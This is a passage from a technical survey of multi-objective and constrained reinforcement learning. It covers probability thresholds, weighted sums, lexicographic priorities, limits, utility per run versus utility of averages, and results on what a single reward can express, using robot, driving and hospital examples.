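| One sure requirement, several thresholds of the form "at least p" | exponential |
| Several thresholds, with clocks | exponential |
| One sure requirement and several thresholds, with clocks | doubly exponential |

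If a run can leave its targets again, the agent has to remember which ones it has visited. Berthon and colleagues note that even deciding whether a policy can visit all of them with probability 1 is then PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial algorithm very unlikely. According to Sproston, the tools PRISM, Storm and mcsta can check several thresholds at once, and people have used such requirements for autonomous driving and for planning mobile robots' tasks.

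### Trading a learned task against cost

In the work described so far, a person wrote the requirements. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns the task from demonstrations instead. In one example, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and stay away from coral reefs. The program builds an automaton that accepts the demonstrated runs and similar ones, and gives each transition a probability based on how often it occurs in the demonstrations. The probability of a run under this automaton measures how strongly the demonstrator seems to prefer that run, not how likely it is to succeed.

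The program generalises by merging similar states of the automaton, and it can merge too many. In a test with five demonstrations, a robot had to reach a charging station without touching lava and dry itself on a carpet if it got wet. With an aggressive merging setting, the program learned only that the robot must reach the station. Watanabe and colleagues solve this by merging only states that are equivalent under a separately written safety rule, so the learned automaton never accepts an unsafe run. A learned task can also contain accidental patterns. With a milder setting, the learned automaton required the robot to go from the carpet to the station in one step, because the robot had done so in every demonstration that included the carpet.

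The robot then needs a strategy that completes the task whatever other moving things do. For each strategy, the program computes the highest energy use and the highest preference penalty that can occur. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the run's probability under the automaton. For the underwater robot with moving fish, one strategy on the Pareto front is guaranteed to use at most 40 units of energy, with a penalty of at most 40.7. Another uses up to 59 units but keeps the penalty to at most 20.0. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the environment behaved randomly, the robot always completed the task within the guaranteed limits.

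On a laptop, computing the front took about 18 minutes for this game, which has about 15,600 states, and 27 minutes for a game with two moving agents and 39,600 states. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the game, but each additional moving agent multiplies the number of states.

### Learning in an unknown environment

If the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, meeting several probability thresholds is at least as hard as meeting one, so Yang and colleagues' result about sample bounds still applies. PAC guarantees for LTL therefore need extra information, such as the smallest transition probability. A method that Palasamudram and colleagues mention uses the mixing time, which measures how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the process is likely to be. The guarantee they prove for their own algorithm covers only a single event.

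One can estimate the transition probabilities from data and solve the linear program for the estimated model, but the answer is reliable only if the thresholds leave some slack. For the robot with two targets, suppose the estimated probability that action a reaches target 1 is 0.89 instead of 0.9, and the missing 0.01 is assigned to a dead end. The program still has a solution for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4. But it has no solution for thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, even though they are attainable and lie exactly on the front. With an error in the other direction, the program could have a solution for thresholds that no policy can meet.

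Other learning methods rank objectives by priority instead of using several thresholds. The algorithm in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* prioritises satisfying an ω-regular requirement and then maximises the long-run average reward. Berthon and colleagues also mention earlier work on learning several ω-regular requirements in order of priority.

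*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers several agents in an unknown environment, where each agent has its own requirement on finite runs. An agent gets a reward at the end of a run that satisfies its requirement, as with the reward machine for an ordered visit. After training, the program freezes the policies and uses new runs to compute simultaneous confidence intervals for all the event probabilities. These intervals can show that the learned policies meet their thresholds, but if the policies fail, the intervals can't show that the thresholds are unattainable.

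A tester who wants several confidence intervals to hold at once needs more evidence for each. If the tester checks five events at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 25%. By the union bound, 99% confidence for each event gives 95% for all five together. To show that each of five kinds of failure has a probability below 1 in 1,000, the tester then needs about 4,600 runs without any failure instead of 3,000. The tester can use the same runs for all five events.

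### When each run affects a different person

Choosing randomly between actions can meet thresholds that no single action meets, but the people affected may object. Suppose a hospital limits the risk of a serious complication to 5%, and an expensive treatment has a risk of 1% while a cheap one has a risk of 10%. A policy that randomly gives 5/9 of patients the expensive treatment and the rest the cheap one has an overall risk of exactly 5%, but every patient who gets the cheap treatment faces twice the permitted risk.

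One reply is that all patients face the same 5% risk before the toss. It is more convincing when the coin decides who gets something scarce. If the two targets are people waiting for help and the robot can reach only one of them, a fair coin gives them chances of 55% and 45%. Without the coin, one of them has only a 10% or 20% chance. In the hospital, the coin only saves money, and the patients who get the cheap treatment bear the risk.

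Watanabe and colleagues restrict their robots to deterministic strategies for a related reason. They care about how a robot behaves in one deployment, rather than on average over many.

Restricting the robot to deterministic policies can greatly reduce the probabilities it can achieve when there are few decisions. With a single choice between a and b, a deterministic robot can't meet thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 unless the first is lowered to 0.2 or the second to 0.1. With many decisions, the reduction is often small, but the best policy can be hard to find. Suppose chance sends the robot to one of 50 rooms, each with a known probability, and in each room it chooses between target 1 and target 2. If it flips a fair coin in every room, it reaches each target with probability 0.5. To do the same without coins, it has to divide the rooms into two groups with exactly equal total probability. This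 is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. If no exact division exists, the robot can usually still get close to 0.5 for both targets. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) mentions work by Delgrange and colleagues on checking several requirements for deterministic policies with finite memory.

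Banning coin tosses doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a deterministic policy can use the environment's randomness instead. In Sproston's example, an attempt to reach place 1 succeeds with probability one half and otherwise returns the agent to the start. A deterministic policy that tries once, and goes to place 2 if the attempt fails, reaches each place with probability one half. A hospital could likewise assign treatments by whether a patient arrives in an even or an odd minute.

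To protect each patient, the hospital has to apply the 5% limit to the risk that remains after it chooses the treatment, much as a shield can measure risk from the current state. Every patient then gets the expensive treatment, and the average risk falls to 1%.

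## Weights, priorities and limits in multi-objective reinforcement learning

A Pareto front shows which combinations of probabilities are attainable, but someone still has to choose one. Multi-objective reinforcement learning makes this choice part of training. At each step, the agent receives one reward for each objective, and a rule ranks its policies by their expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$. If objective $i$ is to reach a target, an undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival makes $J_i$ the probability of reaching it.

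In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the rule for combining objectives may take a weighted sum of the returns, give one objective strict priority over another, or set limits on some returns and maximise the rest.

### Weights

Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number, most commonly as a weighted sum. An agent that loses reward for every accident maximises a weighted sum of task reward and safety, with the penalty as the weight on safety.

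Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use the example of a car learning to overtake to work out how large such a penalty has to be. A run with an accident has a total reward of $-r$, and every other run has one between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the expected reward by about $pr$. When $pr$ is tiny, the car can gain more from reckless overtaking than it loses through accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that to keep the accident probability down to $p$, the penalty must be far larger than $1/p$.

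The penalty needed depends on how much the car gains by being reckless. The gain can't exceed 2, so a penalty of $2/p$ makes any policy with an accident probability of $p$ or more worse than a policy without accidents. If recklessness gains only 0.1, a penalty of $0.1/p$ is enough, but the designer rarely knows the gain before training.

Large penalties make the total reward vary enormously between runs. Its variance is about

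$$\operatorname{Var}\approx p\,r^2$$

With an accident probability of one in a million and a penalty of 2 million, the variance of the total reward is about 4 million and the standard deviation about 2,000, while the rewards for overtaking differ by at most 2. The car would need about 400 million runs to estimate its expected reward with a standard error of 0.1. Training methods that multiply a gradient by the total reward of each run have the same problem. The penalty has no effect on most batches of runs, because they contain no accident, but when an accident does occur, its penalty outweighs all the other rewards in the batch. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the total reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

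An agent that estimates the accident probability as a separate objective also needs about 400 million runs to get a standard error of 5%, because accidents are just as rare. But it can learn to overtake from ordinary runs, without an occasional huge penalty disturbing its estimates.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the safety rules out of the learning. A learned policy chooses only the car's target speed, its target position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. A planner that doesn't learn then finds the best path for the next second, rejecting paths that leave the road or come too close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. They demonstrated this on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and many have to cross over. They provide videos but no accident rates and no comparison with a penalty.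 Because the planner relies on predictions, an unexpected swerve by another car could still cause a crash.

Weights also fail when the required policy is a mixture. The robot that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin reaches its targets with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under action a, and 0.2 and 0.8 under action b. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the targets, a scores higher than b by

$$0.7\,(w_1-w_2)$$

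The robot should therefore always choose a if $w_1$ is larger and always choose b if $w_2$ is larger. Neither policy meets the requirement of at least 0.5 for target 1 and 0.4 for target 2. With equal weights, every mixture of a and b has the same score, whether or not it meets the requirement.

Algorithms that adjust the weights during training can fail to resolve this tie. While the robot chooses a, it misses target 2, so the algorithm raises that target's weight until b scores higher. The robot then chooses b and misses target 1. It may keep switching, and training may end with either policy. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the solution may have to be a mixture of policies if several are optimal for the final weights.

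If the robot may not randomise, there can be a suitable policy that no choice of weights selects. Suppose a third action, c, reaches the targets with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. It is the only action that meets the requirement, but for any choice of weights, a or b scores higher. With a weight of 1 on each target, for example, c scores 0.9, while a and b each score 1.

Engineers often guess the weights, train the agent, and adjust the weights until they find its behaviour acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this process semi-blind, because engineers see only the policies for the weights they tried. The guide adds that outcomes need not be proportional to weights, so doubling the weight on a power plant's output may not double the output. For the robot with actions a and b, increasing target 1's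 share of the weight from 49% to 51% raises the probability of reaching it from 0.2 to 0.9, and increasing the share further changes nothing.

Hayes and colleagues also describe two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2012) got acceptable results with a single reward. Brys and colleagues (2013) then tried several ways of combining the two objectives, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

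A well-chosen weight can work about as well as a limit, as it did for the squatting humanoid. But the right weight varies with the task, and according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is unclear how to choose it in advance.

### Strict priorities

A strict priority needs no weights. If safety has priority, the safer of two policies always ranks higher, and task performance matters only when policies are equally safe. Researchers call this a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letters only if their first letters are the same.

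Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, give an algorithm with three levels. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying a safety formula, then the probability of satisfying an LTL formula for the task, and then a discounted reward for the quality of control, such as using little energy. It needs no model of the environment. It runs an automaton for each formula alongside the environment and keeps three estimates for every state-action pair, one for each level. To choose an action, it

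1. keeps only the actions whose safety estimate is within a small tolerance of the best,
2. keeps only those whose task estimate is within a small tolerance of the best remaining one,
3. usually takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, and otherwise picks a remaining action at random.

The random choices prevent the agent from waiting forever when waiting and trying have the same task estimate but waiting earns more reward.

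With these priorities, there may be no best policy. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in one state, but it must visit another state infinitely often and earns nothing there. It can always raise its return by visiting that state less often, but it violates the formula if it stops visiting. The algorithm therefore aims only to get close to the highest possible return.

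They tested it on a grid of 5 by 6 cells, where the agent slipped sideways in 20% of its moves. The agent had to get to the right side of the grid, stay there and keep returning to a certain cell. The safety formula forbade it to spend two steps in a row in one restricted cell. It could cross the grid through the restricted cell, where a sideways slip against an obstacle could hold it in place, or between traps that it could never leave:

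| Route | Probability of staying safe | Probability of doing the task | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the restricted cell | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Between the traps | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The route between the traps is better under the strict priority. If the designer had combined safety and task in a single formula, the agent would have preferred the restricted cell. The agent learned to go between the traps, and on the right side it collected a return of about 85 out of a possible 88. Training took about 131,000 episodes of about 1,000 steps each, although the grid and the two automata together have at most 270 states.

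A critic could object that a strict priority on safety rules out accepting any added risk for more task success, however small the risk. In the grid, the robot gives up 36 percentage points of task success to gain 20 points of safety, which some owners would accept. It would take the same route even if the restricted cell carried a risk of one in a billion. If the safest policy is to stay at the charging station, the task never influences what the robot does.

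In practice, the tolerance makes the rule less strict. Bozkurt and colleagues lowered it gradually from 0.5 to 0.05, so even at the end of training, the agent treated two actions as equally safe if their estimated safety probabilities differed by less than 5 percentage points. The agent applies this tolerance at every step, so the risks can add up, as they can with a shield that measures risk from the present state. Their proof requires a tolerance small enough to rule out all but the safest actions.

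A thresholded priority explicitly allows some risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines one version, called ConSat. If at least one of two policies is below a safety level $c$, the safer one ranks higher. If both reach $c$, the one that is better at the task ranks higher, regardless of any remaining difference in safety. With $c=0.75$, the agent in the grid should go through the restricted cell. If $c=0.9$ and the agent may randomise, it should take each route in half of its runs, which keeps it safe with probability 0.9 and completes the task with probability 0.82.

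A designer can also combine a ranking with limits. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) use the example of a cart that has to carry an upright pole to a target, passing under an obstacle so low that the pole must tilt. Safety requirements, such as not dropping the pole, rank first, then reaching the target, then keeping the pole nearly upright for comfort. Each safety requirement has its own limit on an expected cost, and reaching the target earns a reward. An uncomfortable trip still counts as a success. Berducci and Grosu mention that self-driving cars may have more than 200 requirements, whose relative importance is hard to determine. Ranking a few classes of requirements avoids having to compare every requirement with every other.

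### Limits

A limit and a thresholded priority favour the same policies as long as some policy meets the limit. If no policy meets it, the limit alone gives no basis for choosing between policies, while the thresholded priority still favours the safest ones.

For the robot with two targets, suppose the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching target 1 while reaching target 2 with probability at least 0.4. The only solution is to choose action a with probability 4/7, which reaches the targets with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The limit therefore determines a single point on the Pareto front, even though no choice of weights makes that point the only optimum.

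However, a limit gives the agent no incentive to reduce risk further once it is met. Under a 1% limit on accidents, a policy with a risk of 0.99% ranks above one with a risk of 0.01% if it earns even slightly more reward. Whenever the limit reduces the reward the agent can earn, the best policy has a risk exactly equal to the limit. Small errors in the agent's risk estimate can then push the true risk over the limit. An estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points when the true risk is 1%, so a cautious designer might train the agent with a limit of 0.8%.

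Many algorithms for constrained MDPs adjust penalty weights, which can help the designer decide how strict to make a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret such a weight as a measure of how much reward the agent gives up to meet the limit. In the grid, moving runs from the restricted cell to the route between the traps lowers task success by 1.8 percentage points for each point of safety gained. An owner who considers this loss small can make the limit stricter. The designer can also keep the limit and add a moderate penalty for the remaining risk, so that the agent stays further inside the limit where extra safety sacrifices little reward.

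### Utility of each run and utility of averages

A utility function $u$ turns the returns on all objectives into one number. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of returns from one run, the designer can apply $u$ to the averages or average the utilities of the individual runs:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Researchers call the first the scalarised expected return (SER) and the second the expected scalarised return (ESR). Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a daily journey. The traveller may want to balance time, cost and comfort on average over many days, or on every journey. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that the two criteria agree if $u$ is a weighted sum, because averaging and weighted addition can be done in either order. For other utility functions, the two can rank policies differently.

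Suppose a robot has two tasks, A and B, and the utility is the smaller of the two returns. One robot alternates, doing only A in one run and only B in the next. Another does both in 40% of its runs and neither in the rest:

| Robot | Does A | Does B | Utility of the averages | Average utility of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 40% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

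The alternating robot meets a requirement of 50% for each task, but it never does both tasks in the same run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example. One policy's average returns are 1.5 times another's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every run.

*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites the survey's rule of thumb that the utility should be applied to average returns if the agent will use the policy many times and the returns add up. For the opposite case, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan. Each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, so a good average over all patients doesn't help someone whose treatment goes badly.

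Safety requirements can need either reading:

| Requirement | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel and hit nobody on the same trip | Each run |
| Give no patient more than a set total dose | Each run |
| Keep a factory's average daily emissions under a limit | The average |
| Have an accident in at most 1% of shifts | Each run for the event, the average for the limit |

Every threshold on an event probability works like the one in the last row, because the indicator of the event is a utility of a single run and the threshold applies to its average over runs. If two things have to happen in the same run, the designer should therefore define them as one event. Separate thresholds of 50% for A and B allow the alternating robot, while a threshold on the event "A and B" rules it out.

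*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the utility to the rewards at every step and adds up the results. If the utility is the smaller of the two returns, a run that does A at one step and B at the next has a utility of 1 for the whole run but 0 at each step, because neither step does both tasks. The paper also notes that these criteria generally require policies with memory and randomness. For example, a robot that should do both tasks in one run has to remember which it has already done.

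### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate ask when an ordinary reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action, can express a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and memoryless. Skalse and Abate use a stricter criterion, under which the reward must rank all policies in the right order. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to identify the better of two imperfect ones.

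Under this definition, they prove that a single reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards. They compare this result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

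The robot with two targets shows why a single reward can't express a threshold. Under any single reward, the score of a mixture is a linear function of λ, the probability of choosing a, so as λ goes from 0 to 1 the score must rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant. But if the robot should maximise its chance of reaching target 1 while reaching target 2 with probability at least 0.4, the score would have to rise until λ is 4/7 and then fall.

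Strict priorities fail for a different reason. In the grid, any weight on safety above 1.8 makes the route between the traps optimal, as the strict priority does, but no finite weight reproduces the strict priority's ranking of every pair of policies. For example, an agent that never moves is perfectly safe but never does the task. The strict priority ranks it above an agent that goes between the traps in all but one of a billion runs and uses the restricted cell in that one. A weighted sum agrees only if the weight on safety is above about 3 billion, and the weight has to be larger still if the second agent uses the restricted cell even more rarely.

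Skalse and Abate prove that the same limitation applies to ranking policies by their worst objective and by the number of thresholds they meet, except in cases where the tasks become trivial. For example, if every policy meets a safety threshold, the threshold has no effect and the task reward alone is enough.

#### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather have 900,000 dollars for certain than a 50% chance of 2 million. Economists model this preference with a utility that grows more slowly as the amount rises, such as its logarithm. One might hope to build such a utility into the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same way, their returns must satisfy

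$$G_1=b\,G_2+a$$

for some constants $a$ and $b>0$. A logarithm isn't of this form. They leave open whether the result holds for discount factors below 0.5, which people hardly ever use.

Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but an ordinary reward doesn't depend on past earnings unless the state includes them. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that can't happen in a given environment. The right reward may exist for an environment where no state can occur twice, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to construct it, and it might not work anywhere else.

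#### Keeping options open

Skalse and Abate also study what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need not go back, but it must never enter a state from which it can't. For any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising all such states. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

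Requirements like this can make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates how easily a robot slips, a robot that has learned to avoid icy ledges is probably safer in reality than one that has only learned not to fall. Some shields already enforce a modal requirement by blocking actions that would leave the agent with no sufficiently safe policy.

#### What memory can restore

An ordinary reward can express some tasks only if the state includes a memory of the run so far. One example is visiting places in order, where the reward machine provides that memory.

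The same approach can capture aversion to risk. The gambler with the favourable coin can record his capital in the state and receive a reward of

$$\ln\frac{\text{capital after the flip}}{\text{capital before the flip}}$$

for each flip. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of his final capital minus the logarithm of his starting capital. To maximise the average, he should stake a fifth of his money each time. Staking everything has an average of minus infinity, because it can ruin him. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also covers sequences in which the recorded capital doesn't match the earlier wins and losses.

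Memory doesn't help with thresholds on averages. A robot can remember that it has visited target 1 in this run, but the requirement concerns how often it visits target 1 over all runs. An MDP with memory in its state is still an MDP, so the theorem about weighted sums applies to it too. Skalse and Abate suggest that rankings by the worst objective may require a policy that takes past rewards into account. Their suggestion fits a utility applied to each run better than it fits their own definition, which uses expected discounted returns. A memoryless policy that randomises can achieve every combination of expected discounted returns that a policy with memory can.

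A reward that has to work in an unknown environment also can't express modal tasks, because a record of where the agent has been doesn't show which places it could still reach.

Agents can still learn such tasks with specialised algorithms. If the utility of the expected returns is a smooth function $U$, Skalse and Abate suggest following its gradient:

$$\nabla U=\sum_{i}\frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i$$

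This looks like a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy improves.

#### Comparing ways to specify a task

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a task. It defines one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

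No known method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Five methods can each express a task that the other four can't: reward machines, LTL, long-run average rewards, adding a term that depends on the policy itself (such as a bonus for acting randomly), and applying a non-linear function to the expected return. Some methods can express everything that these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them efficiently in general.

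These results are consistent with the proof that a reward machine exists for every ω-regular requirement, because that proof uses long-run average rewards and concerns only the best policies, whereas Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of all policies. They also consider only memoryless policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce these. A formula about visiting places in order therefore ranks only robots that can't remember where they have been.

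Skalse and Abate's results also matter for methods that learn a reward from human judgements or demonstrations. Many of these methods assume that a single reward for each step can represent what people want. Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption is wrong in many situations. For example, if people judge robots by a safety threshold, a learned reward of this kind can only approximate their judgements.

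### The dispute over a single reward

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defend the use of a single reward in *Reward Is Enough*. They hypothesise that an agent could acquire the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skills, by maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. They treat multi-objective and risk-sensitive problems as special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover.

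Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single reward is the special case, because a list of rewards may have only one entry. They also argue that even if a single reward can produce intelligence, it carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. In *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018), Vamplew and colleagues had pointed out that ethical, legal and safety rules require an agent to consider several factors that can conflict. They recommend keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, such as a threshold.

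The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask how intelligence could arise, while Vamplew and colleagues ask whether people can specify what they want. A very capable agent could still have a reward that omits something important.

A defender of the single reward can appeal to the theory of rational choice. Skalse and Abate describe work by Bowling and colleagues (2022) and others, who add further axioms to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational preferences and prove that preferences satisfying them all correspond to a single reward. The original axioms imply that a coin toss between two options can't be better than both of them. Somebody who requires probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the two targets prefers the coin toss to either action, which violates those axioms.

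The axioms seem right for the hospital that tosses a coin to save money, but they are less convincing when the targets are two people waiting for help. A defender of the axioms can answer that the outcome is incompletely described, and add to the state whether the robot gave both people a chance. A single reward could then favour the coin toss. But the designer has to anticipate this and decide how much fairness is worth compared with everything else.

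Hayes and colleagues, who include Vamplew, also have practical objections, which don't depend on the axioms. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir decides how much flood risk to accept for more electricity, but Hayes and colleagues think a government should make that decision. A single reward also makes it harder to find out why an agent did something. If a household robot breaks a vase, its estimates may show only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451. Separate estimates could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of running into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then check whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave it too much weight.

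People also change their minds about such trade-offs. An agent that has learned policies for different weights can switch policies when its owner's preferences change, while an agent trained on a single reward usually has to learn again.
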